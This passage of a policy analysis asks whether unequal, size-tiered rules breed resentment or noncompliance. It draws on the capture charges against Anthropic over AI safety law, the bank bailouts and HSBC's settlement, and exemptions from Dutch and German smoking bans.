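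The experiment tested harsher treatment of big businesses, not favoritism toward them, so no small-business owner learned that a big business would face a lighter penalty. The closest thing to a favored company was a small business whose owner saw that big ones faced triple the penalty. These owners complied about as much as small-business owners who saw equal penalties, so knowing about their advantage did not make them careless.

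### The charge of regulatory capture

Tiered rules are also an answer to the accusation that AI safety laws protect the largest developers from competition. The most prominent person to make this accusation is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed the company for state laws that he said were damaging startups, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing".

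Sacks repeated the charge after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a federal law in November 2026. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators working inside AI companies, and limits on how quickly AI can help build its successors. According to VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026), Sacks replied that these are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and that the plan would not work for the many small, customized models that businesses use.

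His point about fixed costs is sound, but it applies only if the law covers small developers. Under thresholds like those in SB 53, a company that trained a small model to sort insurance claims would have no obligations. Amodei describes his outline as "frontier AI legislation", which suggests he does not mean to cover such models. Someone who shares Sacks's concern could ask Congress to write a high threshold into the law.

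VandeHei and Allen add that AI safety advocates have long warned about smaller models, especially those that people can download and customize until few safeguards remain. This point supports regulation, but a law that covered those models would reach many small developers, making the problem of fixed costs harder to avoid.

Other parts of Amodei's plan do not look like protection for a dominant company. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that obeying the federal law should not shield a company from lawsuits. A company seeking protection would normally ask for the opposite. This is not conclusive, since Anthropic could cope with 50 different state laws more easily than a startup could.

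The charge is more plausible when it concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that both companies have warned policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models, and that companies selling access to closed models stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. Open-weight models also raise a real safety concern, because a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

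Self-interest and sincere concern often lead people to support the same law. The economist Bruce Yandle called this pattern "Bootleggers and Baptists", after the illegal liquor sellers who profited from bans on Sunday sales that Baptists supported on moral grounds. As the think tank R Street notes, such alliances need not be cynical. Anthropic could believe everything it says about the dangers of AI and still profit from the rules it proposes.

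The accusers have interests too. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) pointed out that Sacks and others on the White House AI policy team came from wealthy Silicon Valley technology circles. The Little Tech Association has about 200 member companies, and its largest funders include the startup investor Y Combinator. According to Axios, one of its first actions was to urge the United States not to ban access to Chinese open-source models. Startups that build products on free models would lose from such a ban. These interests don't make the accusers wrong, but if they stop a safety law, Anthropic and OpenAI will also escape its duties.

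Some critics of Amodei want a stricter law that his company did not design. Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the AI industry cannot be relied on to restrain itself, and that outside monitoring of banks works only because the government can impose serious penalties. Connor Leahy, of the campaign group ControlAI, told Axios that "regulation should never come from industry". Leahy and Sacks both object to Anthropic's influence, but they want nearly opposite things from Congress.

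### How capture would work

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 interviews conducted in early 2024 with AI policy experts, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most feared that regulatory capture by industry would produce weak regulation or none at all. Experts in only three interviews discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, and one of them dismissed the idea of regulatory barriers because the cost of training frontier models already keeps small companies out.

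Another expert said that large companies may want the law to require what they already do. They would then face little extra cost, while their competitors would have to catch up. SB 53 partly fits this description, since large developers write their own frameworks, but it does not require smaller competitors to write them.

The interviews are nearly three years old, and some of the reasoning in them is out of date. One expert thought that AI companies had yet to succeed commercially and so were not trying to keep out competitors. By September 2026 Anthropic had reported two consecutive profitable quarters, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), so it now has more to protect.

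Wei and colleagues also asked how companies influence policy. The most common answer, given in 15 interviews, was agenda-setting, or steering officials toward some problems and away from others. Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and the selective release of information in 9. Most of these methods are legal and leave little public trace. They can also be useful, because officials need technical knowledge that often only the companies have.

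A later study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), also found capture mostly in resistance to rules. It identified 249 instances of 27 methods of capture in 100 news articles. The most common were trying to shape public debate and evading existing laws or interpreting them in disputed ways. Companies and officials most often justified them by claiming that regulation stifles innovation. The researchers say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and news articles tend to cover conflicts more than quiet cooperation.

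### Lobbying and campaign money

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. In the first quarter of 2026, 11 large technology companies spent $20 million on federal lobbying, according to a count by the political reform group Issue One reported in Fortune (2026). Tech Oversight reproduces figures showing that Meta spent $7.1 million, Alphabet $4.1 million, Microsoft $2.6 million, Anthropic $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million.

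Anthropic, the main target of the capture charge, therefore spent less than a quarter as much as Meta, but it is catching up. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* reports that it spent $1.97 million in the second quarter, and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that it spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, still the most of any Big Tech company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). These totals cover all the companies' lobbying, so they cannot show how much went toward safety rules.

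Much more money went into elections, where AI companies and their investors funded opposing sides. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees, got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors. Anthropic gave $40 million to a rival group, Public First Action, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, New York Post, 2026).

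The two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, according to an analysis by The Intercept that Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes. They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI bill in New York's legislature. Groups linked to Anthropic supported him, Leading the Future attacked him, and he lost.

This spending does not look like a united industry buying the law it wants. The money also did not reliably win elections. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans whom AI groups backed lost in November. The spending may still influence legislators who never face such a campaign. For example, a state senator who saw how much Bores's opponents spent might write a bill about something other than AI.

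### Telling capture from a slogan

Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. This definition excludes failed lobbying, lobbying that persuades legislators to pass a good law, and bad laws that industry did not influence.

Someone who alleges capture should therefore be able to name a clause and say whom it harms. Researchers could then ask whether a cheaper rule would be equally safe. If a $20,000 test found the same dangers as a $3 million audit, the extra cost would mainly keep competitors out. Researchers could also compare drafts of the law with what companies requested and check whether independent experts had asked for the same wording.

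The remedy an accuser proposes also suggests what concerns him. Someone who fears for startups can ask for a higher threshold, simpler forms or public money for testing. If he rejects the law even with all of these changes, startups are probably not his main concern.

| Case | Who gains | Evidence of influence | Possible public benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposed law | Large developers, if it also covers small ones | Anthropic's chief executive wrote the outline, but Congress has not passed it | Outsiders could check dangerous models |
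| Restrictions on open-weight models | Companies that sell closed models | OpenAI and Anthropic have warned policymakers about open models | Fewer people could remove a model's safeguards |
| An exemption for Mistral from duties in the EU's AI Act | Mistral, a French AI startup | A former French minister with ties to the company lobbied for it | Lower costs for a young company |
| The cut in SB 53's maximum penalty | Large frontier developers | Several business groups opposed the bill, but this does not show who obtained the cut | It may have helped the bill to pass |

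Amodei's plan does not yet meet the definition because it has not become law. Wei and colleagues describe an attempt to exempt Mistral, which shows that small companies can also have powerful supporters. The cut in SB 53's penalty is closest to what most of the experts feared because it weakened a rule for the largest developers, though ordinary bargaining could also explain it.

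## Finance after the 2008 bailouts

American banking law also puts its heaviest duties on the largest firms, and many Americans believe those firms get away with more than smaller ones do. This belief has better support than the similar belief about large AI developers. Outsiders can only guess why OpenAI has paid no penalty under SB 53, but in 2013 the U.S. attorney general told the Senate that some banks had become so large that they were difficult to prosecute. Banking is therefore a good case for studying how people respond when they have strong grounds to suspect favoritism.

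### The rescues

In October 2008, as the financial crisis threatened several large banks, Congress created the $700 billion Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). On October 13, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson announced a rescue plan that covered the ten largest commercial banks and three former investment banks, according to the Chicago Booth paper *Paulson's Gift*. One of the three was Goldman Sachs, which Paulson had run before joining the government.

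In *Paulson's Gift*, the research paper behind that article, the economists Veronesi and Zingales estimate that the plan raised the value of investors' claims on the banks by $131 billion and cost taxpayers between $25 billion and $47 billion. The gain exceeded the cost because the plan made bankruptcies less likely. A taxpayer could accept these estimates and still object that taxpayers had paid for a gain that went to the banks' investors.

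Among the largest banks, Veronesi and Zingales found that Citigroup and the former investment banks gained most, while JP Morgan lost. Calomiris and Khan (2015), in *An Assessment of TARP Assistance to Financial Institutions*, write that officials pressured the largest banks to join the first program. Officials later made further, sometimes riskier, investments in those they considered "too big to fail". The government therefore gave the largest banks special treatment, though some had not asked for it.

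### Why HSBC escaped conviction

At least $881 million in drug money passed through the American subsidiary of HSBC, a London-based bank. The subsidiary had put Mexico in its lowest risk category and failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC's Mexican affiliate. The HSBC group also processed about $660 million in payments that US sanctions prohibited, sometimes after removing the names of the countries involved.

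Prosecutors filed four felony charges against HSBC on December 11, 2012, although people often say the bank was never charged. They suspended the charges under a five-year deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors hold off as long as a company meets their conditions. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *HSBC Holdings Plc. and HSBC Bank USA N.A. Admit to Anti-Money Laundering*, HSBC admitted the facts, agreed to pay about $1.92 billion and accepted an outside monitor. It did not plead guilty, and no executive or employee faced prosecution. One analyst estimated that the settlement equaled about five weeks of the bank's income.

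Three months later, Attorney General Eric Holder told senators that the size of some institutions made it "difficult for us to prosecute them", because criminal charges might damage the national or even world economy. The Washington Post reported that he declined to comment on HSBC specifically. PBS's *Eric Holder Backtracks Remarks on "Too Big to Jail"* reports that he retreated in May 2013, telling a House committee that "banks are not too big to jail".

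*Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, contains the best evidence on the HSBC decision, in the form of internal Treasury emails. In early September 2012, the Justice Department's money-laundering section recommended that HSBC plead guilty. On September 10, George Osborne, Britain's finance minister, warned the chairman of the Federal Reserve that prosecuting a bank like HSBC could spread financial panic. He also suggested that the United States was demanding more from British banks than from comparable American ones. OpenAI now makes a similar complaint, accusing California of singling it out.

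The next day, American bank regulators told prosecutors that if HSBC pleaded guilty, the regulators would have to consider a hearing on whether to revoke its license to operate in the United States. British regulators said that even the threat of this could cause a global financial disaster. The prosecutors replied that their leaders were "very strongly considering a prosecution" but first wanted to understand the consequences. In November, Holder and his colleagues offered HSBC the deferred agreement.

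Fear of a wider crisis most likely explains that choice, but the emails do not prove it. The Justice Department gave the committee no records of its own reasoning, so the Republican staff had to infer it from what Treasury officials wrote. They state in their summary that Holder's department overruled its own section out of concern for the financial system, but in the body of the report they write only that the emails "appear to show" this. They were also investigating a Democratic administration, and the committee never officially adopted their report.

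If the staff are right, prosecutors spared HSBC to protect its depositors, its employees and other banks. That motive is more respectable than friendship with its executives, but it is still favoritism based on size, because a small bank that had laundered the same money could not have argued that prosecuting it would do such wide harm. The Treasury had told prosecutors that it could not meaningfully assess the economic impact of a prosecution, so they may have relied on untested warnings.

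HSBC still had bargaining power after the decision. Holder's offer was supposedly final, yet the bank negotiated for another month. Under the first draft, an executive with a failing compliance score would have lost the whole year's bonus. The final version covered only senior executives and said a failing score *could* cost them the bonus. If penalties and profit decide what firms do, this change mattered, because shareholders paid the fine and the bonus rule was one of the few terms that could cost executives their own money.

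### Trust fell before the bailouts

Gallup has asked Americans about their confidence in banks for decades. The table shows the share with "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence, from Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026).

| June | Banks | Big business | Recent events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 49% | 18% | None of the rescues had begun |
| 2007 | 41% | 18% | The housing market was weakening |
| 2008 | 32% | 20% | The government had helped JP Morgan buy the failing bank Bear Stearns |
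| 2009 | 22% | 16% | TARP and a deep recession |
| 2012 | 21% | 21% | A slow recovery |
| 2013 | 26% | 22% | The HSBC settlement and Holder's testimony |
| 2020 | 38% | 19% | The start of the pandemic |
| 2026 | 28% | 17% | |

The bailouts can explain at most part of the 28-point fall in confidence in banks between 2006 and 2012. Confidence had already fallen eight points by June 2007, before any rescue. By June 2008, four months before TARP, it had fallen 17 points in total, although some people may have been angry about Bear Stearns by then. Confidence did not fall after the HSBC settlement and Holder's testimony. It was five points higher in June 2013 than a year earlier, although with samples of about 1,000 people the increase may be due to chance.

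Americans' confidence in big business hardly changed, so their loss of confidence in banks was not just part of a loss of faith in all large companies. But the recession, rather than perceived favoritism, could still explain that loss, because people also blamed banks in particular for causing the crisis.

The Financial Trust Index, a survey by two American business schools, asked more directly about the government's role. *Anti-Trust America*, a City Journal article by the index's creators, reports that about 80 percent of respondents in December 2008 felt less confident about investing because of the type of government intervention. It also reports that half thought Paulson had acted in the interest of Goldman Sachs, a figure that leaves out people without an opinion. According to Management-Issues' *Restoring trust could take generations*, 40 percent of all respondents thought he had served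 Goldman Sachs, 40 percent thought he had served the country and 20 percent had no opinion.

In the same survey, 70 percent of those who blamed the crisis on poor corporate governance or too little regulation had lost trust, compared with 54 percent of those who blamed other causes. Both groups had lived through the same recession, so their beliefs about its causes probably affected their trust too. But those who had lost the most money may also have been the most inclined to blame bankers and regulators.

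The index has no measurement from before the bailouts, which limits its use. Chicago Booth, which helps run it, reports that 40 percent of Americans trusted banks at the end of 2008 and 41 percent at the end of 2018, with the worst dip in 2011. It attributes the dip to the rigging of the Libor interest rate and JP Morgan's "London Whale" trading losses, but both scandals received most of their press coverage in 2012. Anger about the economy also peaked in 2011, at 62 percent, so an economic explanation fits the dip at least as well.

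Confidence in banks also recovered abroad, although no government had undone its bailouts. In the 25 countries that the crisis hit hardest, median confidence fell from 57 percent to 37 percent by 2012 and reached a record 63 percent in 2025, according to Gallup's *Trust in Banks Recovers Nearly 20 Years After Crisis* (2026). In Ireland it fell to 13 percent and then recovered to 64 percent. People had come to feel more comfortable living on their incomes, and confidence in banks closely followed that feeling. Many of these countries had also tightened their banking rules, and Gallup cannot separate the two effects.

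The United States is an exception, with confidence at least 14 points below its earlier peak. Lasting resentment of the bailouts could be one reason, but Americans now have little confidence in most institutions. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* reports average confidence of 27 percent across 14 institutions in 2026, about the same as for banks.

Trust in small banks would make a better comparison, because a recession should hurt the reputation of all lenders, while favoritism should mainly hurt the largest. Chicago Booth's *Booth/Kellogg Financial Trust Index Reveals Heightened Public Trust in Local Banks* suggests that small lenders were well trusted by December 2015. But people may like a local bank because they know the manager, regardless of what they think of TARP.

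### Support for bailouts and for bank rules

Americans turned against the bailouts. According to the Pew Research Center (2013), the share who thought TARP was the right thing to do fell from 57 percent in 2008 to 39 percent in February 2012, when 52 percent thought it was wrong. These people were rejecting a favor to banks, not necessarily asking for stricter rules. But in the December 2008 survey, a majority said that the government must regulate financial markets, even though most disliked what it was doing.

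*Banklash*, by Culpepper, Jung and Lee, reports a kind of experiment that nobody seems to have tried with AI companies. In early 2020, about 17,500 people in Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Switzerland and the United States each read one news article. Some read about a real scandal at a large bank, which for Americans was Wells Fargo's mistreatment of its customers. Others read a version that blamed the scandal on regulatory capture, including officials who move between government and bank jobs. A control group read about a non-bank company, such as Office Depot. Everyone then answered six questions about bank regulation, which the researchers combined into a score from 1 to 5.

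The plain scandal raised support for stricter rules by 0.10 points and the capture version raised it by 0.12, a difference small enough to be due to chance. News of a scandal made people want slightly stricter rules, but learning that the bank had influence over its regulators added little or nothing. Even the extra 0.02 may overstate the effect of capture, because one of the six questions asked whether former officials should work for banks they used to regulate, which the capture article had just described.

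The researchers repeated the capture test later that year with different banks. The average effect fell to 0.06, and they found no clear effect in Germany, Switzerland or the United States, where the article was about Goldman Sachs. They attributed the American result partly to the heated 2020 election campaign, but proposed this explanation only after seeing the data.

People can dislike banks without strongly supporting regulation. When asked how much they trusted big banks, Americans in one survey most often chose the lowest of nine options. Yet their most common score for support of bank regulation was in the middle of the scale. The wording may have contributed, since three of the six questions about regulation were phrased against it. Someone who gave the same answer to all six would have scored close to the middle.

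Small changes in opinion can still matter if legislators are already considering a law. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform after the crisis, passed in 2010. Culpepper and colleagues report that Republican senators stopped blocking it after a hearing exposed conflicts of interest at Goldman Sachs and drew intense press coverage. This is one case, and the hearing concerned the bank's behavior toward its clients more than any favor from the government.

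Holder's testimony also encouraged critics of the largest banks, according to American Banker's *How Holder's Surprising "Too Big to Jail" Admission Changes Debate*. But the day before he testified, Senator Sherrod Brown and the former bank regulator Sheila Bair had already said that political support for ending "too big to fail" was growing, so his testimony cannot have started the trend.

### Leaving is different from disobeying

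Distrust of banks changed what some customers did. According to City Journal, 25 percent of Americans who did not trust banks withdrew deposits in late 2008 and kept them as cash, compared with 3 percent of those who trusted banks. Withdrawing money is legal, so these customers were protecting themselves without disobeying anyone.

Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker studied a similar reaction in *Trust Busting* (2018). Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, which came to light in December 2008, had ruined victims in some American communities and left other communities almost untouched. People in the affected communities later withdrew more money from investment advisers, including advisers with no connection to Madoff, and put more into banks. Their choice of banks suggests that anger at the bailouts was not their main concern. The bailouts may even have reassured them that their deposits were safe.

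Punishment can also drive customers away. *Banking on Trust*, a study of Indian bank branches, finds that after undercover reporters exposed money laundering in 2013 and the regulator imposed unprecedented penalties, depositors withdrew money from both the guilty banks and innocent banks nearby. A regulator that punishes a large firm to show that it has no favorites may therefore hurt that firm's competitors as well.

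None of these studies tested whether customers or smaller banks broke more rules. Researchers could compare how carefully small banks reported suspicious payments before and after the HSBC settlement. A small bank had no reason to expect the same leniency, since its collapse would not threaten the world economy, and the size of HSBC's fine may have frightened its managers. If small banks' reporting got worse after the settlement, it would therefore be hard to explain by weaker deterrence.

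### The size threshold and the 2018 change

Dodd-Frank required the Federal Reserve to apply stricter standards to every bank holding company with at least $50 billion in assets. These companies had to keep more cash or easily sold assets, plan for their own orderly closure, and pass stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would survive a severe recession.

Mid-sized banks complained that this was unfair. A bank with $60 billion in assets was in the same legal class as JP Morgan, which had about 40 times as much, although the smaller bank's failure would do far less damage. In 2015 Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, asked Congress to raise the threshold, arguing that banks like his posed no systemic risk. His bank had about $40 billion in assets and was approaching the threshold.

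In May 2018, Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion with votes from both parties. The law let the Federal Reserve keep stricter standards for banks above $100 billion where the Fed saw a need, and it did not exempt the largest international banks. The argument for relief succeeded partly because it was reasonable and partly because the banks making it could present themselves as victims of rules meant for Wall Street.

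Silicon Valley Bank had won lighter rules because it was not like the largest banks. It had grown to about $209 billion in assets when it collapsed in March 2023. The government decided that its failure was dangerous after all and protected every depositor, including those with far more than the insured limit of $250,000. Similar help had made people resent the largest banks. Morning Consult's *Government Aid* lists a poll from that month in which the rescue was popular, although most voters called it a bailout.

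The old threshold might not have saved the bank, because the stress tests of the time mostly assumed a recession with low interest rates, and the bank lost money on bonds when rates rose. But the Federal Reserve's own review in April 2023 found that weaker standards and less assertive supervision had contributed to the failure, along with bad management. Legislators writing AI laws face a similar risk with firms just above a threshold. Each firm can honestly say that it is much less dangerous than OpenAI, but if legislators exempt all of them for that reason, they may exempt a group that is dangerous as a whole.

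### From banks to AI developers

Of the four views, the banking evidence best supports the one that favoritism makes people want stricter rules. That support is weak, because ordinary misconduct had almost the same effect as capture. The banking evidence doesn't test the claim that favoritism reduces obedience. The 2018 change supports tiered rules in principle, but it also suggests that a fairness argument can move a threshold too far.

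AI developers have less of the protection that saved HSBC from a conviction. A bank owes money to other banks, so its failure can spread within days, and a guilty plea could have cost HSBC its license. The three main AI laws don't require a developer to hold such a license to train a model, and a fine for a missing safety report would not bankrupt its customers. A prosecutor who spared OpenAI because of its size would need a different justification, and might find one as hospitals, banks and government offices come to depend on a few companies' models.

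Bank regulators have examiners who can inspect a bank's books, so a resentful bank has limited room to disobey. AI regulators depend much more on what companies choose to tell them. Even if researchers showed that small banks kept complying after the HSBC settlement, small AI developers might not.

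## Exemptions in tobacco control

Smoking bans offer better evidence about compliance than banking rules do, because an inspector can check a bar for ashtrays. Inspectors and researchers in the Netherlands did this before, during and after an exemption for small bars.

### The revolt of the small bars

On July 1, 2008, the Netherlands extended its workplace smoking ban to bars and restaurants. A bar could still have a closed smoking room if its staff did not serve customers there. The same rule applied to everyone, but a bar with one small room had no space to add a smoking room.

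Many owners of small bars also objected that the government had justified the ban as protection for employees, when they had no employees. In late 2008 several thousand small bars joined forces to defy the ban and set up a legal defense fund, according to Medical Xpress' *Court spares small Dutch cafe over smoking ban* (2009). LSE Business Review's *How small bars resist smoking bans in the Netherlands* (2016) quotes owners who collected money from customers to pay fines and agreed to phone each other when an inspector arrived. One said he had obeyed for about three months and lost a quarter of his turnover.

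It is uncertain whether small bars suffered more than large ones. A Dutch government document cites a study of the ban's first year that found no link between changes in turnover and a venue's floor area, number of employees or smoking facilities. The study may understate the ban's effect on small bars, because some were already letting customers smoke again that year. Willemsen (2018), in *Tobacco Control Policy in the Netherlands*, writes that the tobacco industry gave the protesters support and legal advice. Willemsen has worked for Dutch anti-smoking organizations, which he acknowledges as a possible source of bias.

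Prosecutors sought a €1,200 fine and a month's closure for the Victoria café, but on April 3, 2009, a court in Breda refused to punish it. Another small café won its case in Groningen. According to Willemsen, the courts considered the smoking ban discriminatory toward small bars without staff, because its purpose was to protect employees. In July the health minister, Ab Klink, promised to rewrite the law and stopped fining such bars in the meantime. The Supreme Court ruled in early 2010 that the ban applied to every bar, but a new government took office that October promising to relax it. From July 2011, customers could legally smoke in bars that had no employees and less than 70 square meters of floor space.

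Opponents of the exemption also complained of unfairness. *Tobacco Control Legislation in the Netherlands* (Lung Cancer News, 2016) explains that Clean Air Nederland, an anti-smoking group, sued the state and argued that widespread violations put law-abiding bars at a competitive disadvantage. The group lost in 2012 but won on appeal in March 2013, and the Supreme Court upheld that ruling on October 10, 2014. According to Tobacco Control Laws, a legal database, the Supreme Court found that the exemption violated Article 8 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which requires protection from smoke in indoor public places. The court therefore relied on a health treaty, whether or not the judges accepted the argument about competition.

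Larger bars kept their original advantage, smoking rooms, for another five years. The Supreme Court ended these in September 2019, according to NL Times' *Ban upheld* (2019).

### Compliance by year

The research company INTRAVAL measured compliance for the Dutch inspectorate by sending observers to about 600 randomly chosen venues each quarter, according to its report *Inventarisatie naleefniveau rookvrije horeca najaar 2013*. The observers looked for smokers and ashtrays, so the results do not depend on what owners reported.

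The Trimbos Institute, a Dutch research center on addiction, reports that between 2009 and 2013 at least 95 percent of venues of nearly every type complied, including restaurants, hotels and theaters. Compliance among bars and clubs ranged from 49 to 73 percent.

The table covers bars and clubs over a longer period. Willemsen gives the figures for 2008 and 2010. The others come from DutchNews' *Smoking ban flouted in many small cafes* (2009), a Dutch government letter to parliament, NL Times' *Many bars, clubs still ignore smoking ban* (2015) and Statista's *Share of the pubs and clubs in compliance with the smoking ban*. The sources use different definitions, so small changes between rows mean little.

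| Period | Venues | Complying or free of smoking | Small bars without staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2008 | Pubs and bars | 74% | Covered by the ban |
| July–October 2009 | Bars and cafés | 73% | No fines |
| Early 2010 | Bars and cafés | Just under half had no ashtrays | No fines until the Supreme Court ruled |
| Autumn 2013 | Cafés | 65% | Exempt |
| Autumn 2014 | Bars and clubs | 74% | Exemption ended in October |
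| Autumn 2015 | Pubs and clubs | 93% | Covered by the ban |

### Unfairness or weak enforcement?

The details for 2009 suggest that enforcement affected compliance more than favoritism did, even though compliance was poor while the rules were unequal and rose once they were equal. DutchNews reports that only 15 percent of small cafés allowed smoking before the courts ruled in their favor. The figure for all bars and cafés was apparently about 17 percent, so the owners with the strongest grievance were obeying about as well as everyone else.

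After the rulings, smoking returned to almost half of the small cafés. Their owners had felt unfairly treated all along, but they no longer risked a fine. Many could also reasonably believe that the ban did not apply to them, so this was not quite disobedience.

By early 2010, a little over half of all bars and cafés had put their ashtrays back. Unless small bars without staff made up more than half of the total, some larger bars that the courts had not excused must have done so too. Owners had a commercial reason to do this. In the LSE article, one owner who obeyed the ban said he would lose his customers if neighboring bars put out ashtrays again. An Israeli owner in *Challenges for the smoking ban in Israeli pubs and bars* likewise had "no financial interest in enforcing the law" because the bar next door ignored it. This is close to Levi's contingent consent, although these owners seem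 to have worried more about losing money than about whether others were doing their share.

An earlier Dutch smoking ban shows that weak enforcement can undermine compliance even without a grievance about favoritism. From 1990, smoking was illegal in government agencies and schools, but violators received only written warnings. In 2002, 62 percent of inspected government agencies and 36 percent of educational institutions were breaking the law, according to *Tobacco control policies and perinatal health*. Resentment of favoritism toward others is unlikely to explain the violations by civil servants.

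Glantz (2011) argues in *Failure of policy regarding smoke-free bars in the Netherlands* that the ban failed because the government's publicity campaign did not present it as protection for nonsmokers, the law allowed smoking rooms, and officials reacted to opponents instead of anticipating them.

The improvement after 2014 is harder to attribute. Inspectors were already stricter by then, issuing 1,578 fines from 22,862 inspections in 2014, or about 7 per 100, compared with fewer than 3 per 100 in the summer and autumn of 2009. A quarter of bars and clubs still failed to comply. When the exemption ended, the inspectorate said it planned no extra checks, according to DutchNews' *No increase in inspections planned as ban on smoking extended* (2014). Compliance nevertheless reached 93 percent within a year.

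Equal treatment may have made owners of larger bars more willing to obey. But small bars also faced fines of €600 from January 2015, and inspectors no longer had to check whether a bar had employees or measure its floor. In answers published by the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2014), the responsible minister had blamed poor compliance partly on confusion about where people could smoke. A simple rule would have helped even if no owner cared about fairness.

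Greece and Spain show that equal rules do not ensure equal compliance. Both countries ended their exemptions for small venues in 2010, according to *The so-called "Spanish model"*. *Smoking in public places in six European countries* reports that in 2016, 56 percent of Greek smokers had smoked indoors on their last visit to a bar, compared with 3 percent of Spanish smokers. Differences in enforcement probably explain the gap, though the survey did not test this.

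Weak enforcement therefore probably explains most of the drop in compliance in the Netherlands. Unfairness still mattered because it gave the small bars an argument that persuaded judges and politicians, who then weakened enforcement. A survey of owners' resentment in 2008 would not have shown this indirect effect.

### The German ruling

German law made the same distinction between bars with and without space for a smoking room. Two owners of one-room pubs, in Tübingen and Berlin, challenged it before the Federal Constitutional Court. They said about 70 percent of their customers smoked and could move to a larger bar. A nightclub owner complained that Baden-Württemberg let restaurants have smoking rooms but not nightclubs.

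All three won on July 30, 2008. The court's summary, Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Constitutional complaints in "ban on smoking" cases successful* (2008), sets out an argument that applies well beyond tobacco:

1. Legislators may ban smoking in every bar without exception, because protecting life and health can outweigh an owner's freedom to run a business.
2. They may also choose a weaker ban that takes account of owners' incomes.
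3. If they choose the weaker ban, they have decided that health does not always come first. They must then apply that decision consistently, including to the owners who stand to lose the most.

A one-room pub might therefore have to accept going out of business under a total ban, but not under a law that lets larger pubs keep their smoking customers. The court found the burden on the pubs disproportionate, relying on the right to practice an occupation. For the nightclub, it also relied on the constitution's guarantee of equal treatment.

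Two of the eight judges disagreed with the majority about the pubs. Judge Bryde thought the laws were already consistent, because they aimed to give nonsmokers at least one smoke-free main room in every establishment. Judge Masing pointed out that small businesses get no general exemption from environmental rules just because those rules burden them most. Bryde judged consistency by what the law gave nonsmoking customers, whereas the majority looked at what it cost different owners. A similar disagreement could arise over AI rules, since a duty may protect the public equally whether it applies to a startup or to OpenAI, yet cost the startup far more.

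The court gave legislators until the end of 2009 to choose between a total ban and fairer exceptions. Until then, one-room pubs in the two states could allow smoking if they had at most 75 square meters for customers, served no prepared meals and admitted only adults. JURIST's *Germany constitutional court upholds Bavaria smoking ban* (2008) reports that the same court upheld Bavaria's much stricter ban within weeks. That ruling confirmed that the court objected to the unequal exceptions and not to strictness.

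### How the German states responded

Most German states restored equality by allowing more smoking. The review *Smoke-Free Laws and Direct Democracy Initiatives on Smoking Bans in Germany* (Kohler and Minkner, 2014) lists 13 of the 16 states as permitting "smoking pubs", all except Bavaria, Saarland and, from May 2013, North Rhine-Westphalia.

Bavarian pub owners evaded the state's original smoking law by turning their pubs into members-only "smoking clubs". In 2009, legislators replaced that loophole with exemptions for small pubs and side rooms. Opponents of the exemptions then forced a referendum. On July 4, 2010, 61 percent of voters chose a ban without exemptions, on a turnout of 37.7 percent.

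Voters seem to have responded to special treatment by demanding a stricter law. Kohler and Minkner's count of petitions and other citizens' initiatives supports this interpretation. Of the 12 that began in 2007 or early 2008, 11 opposed smoking bans, while all three that began in 2009 or 2010 wanted stricter ones. However, a single association started seven of the 11 initiatives against bans, so early opposition may have been less widespread than it appears. Similar campaigns for stricter bans in Berlin and Hamburg failed.

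Bavarians may also have voted for cleaner air without caring which bars were exempt. Support for smoking bans often grows once people have lived with one. Support rose in France after a comprehensive ban cut the share of bars where smoking was observed from at least 94 percent to 4 percent, according to *Evaluating the Effectiveness of France's Indoor Smoke-Free Law*. Kohler and Minkner tentatively suggest that a partial ban may itself be a reason people want the law changed.

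### Formula One and the Labour Party

The Dutch and German exemptions were responses to open complaints from small businesses, but in Britain a rich and well-connected industry, Formula One motor racing, got its exemption in private. Before it won the 1997 election, the Labour Party had promised to ban tobacco advertising. In January of that year Bernie Ecclestone, the head of Formula One, had given the party £1 million. The ban threatened tobacco sponsorship, a major source of income for racing teams.

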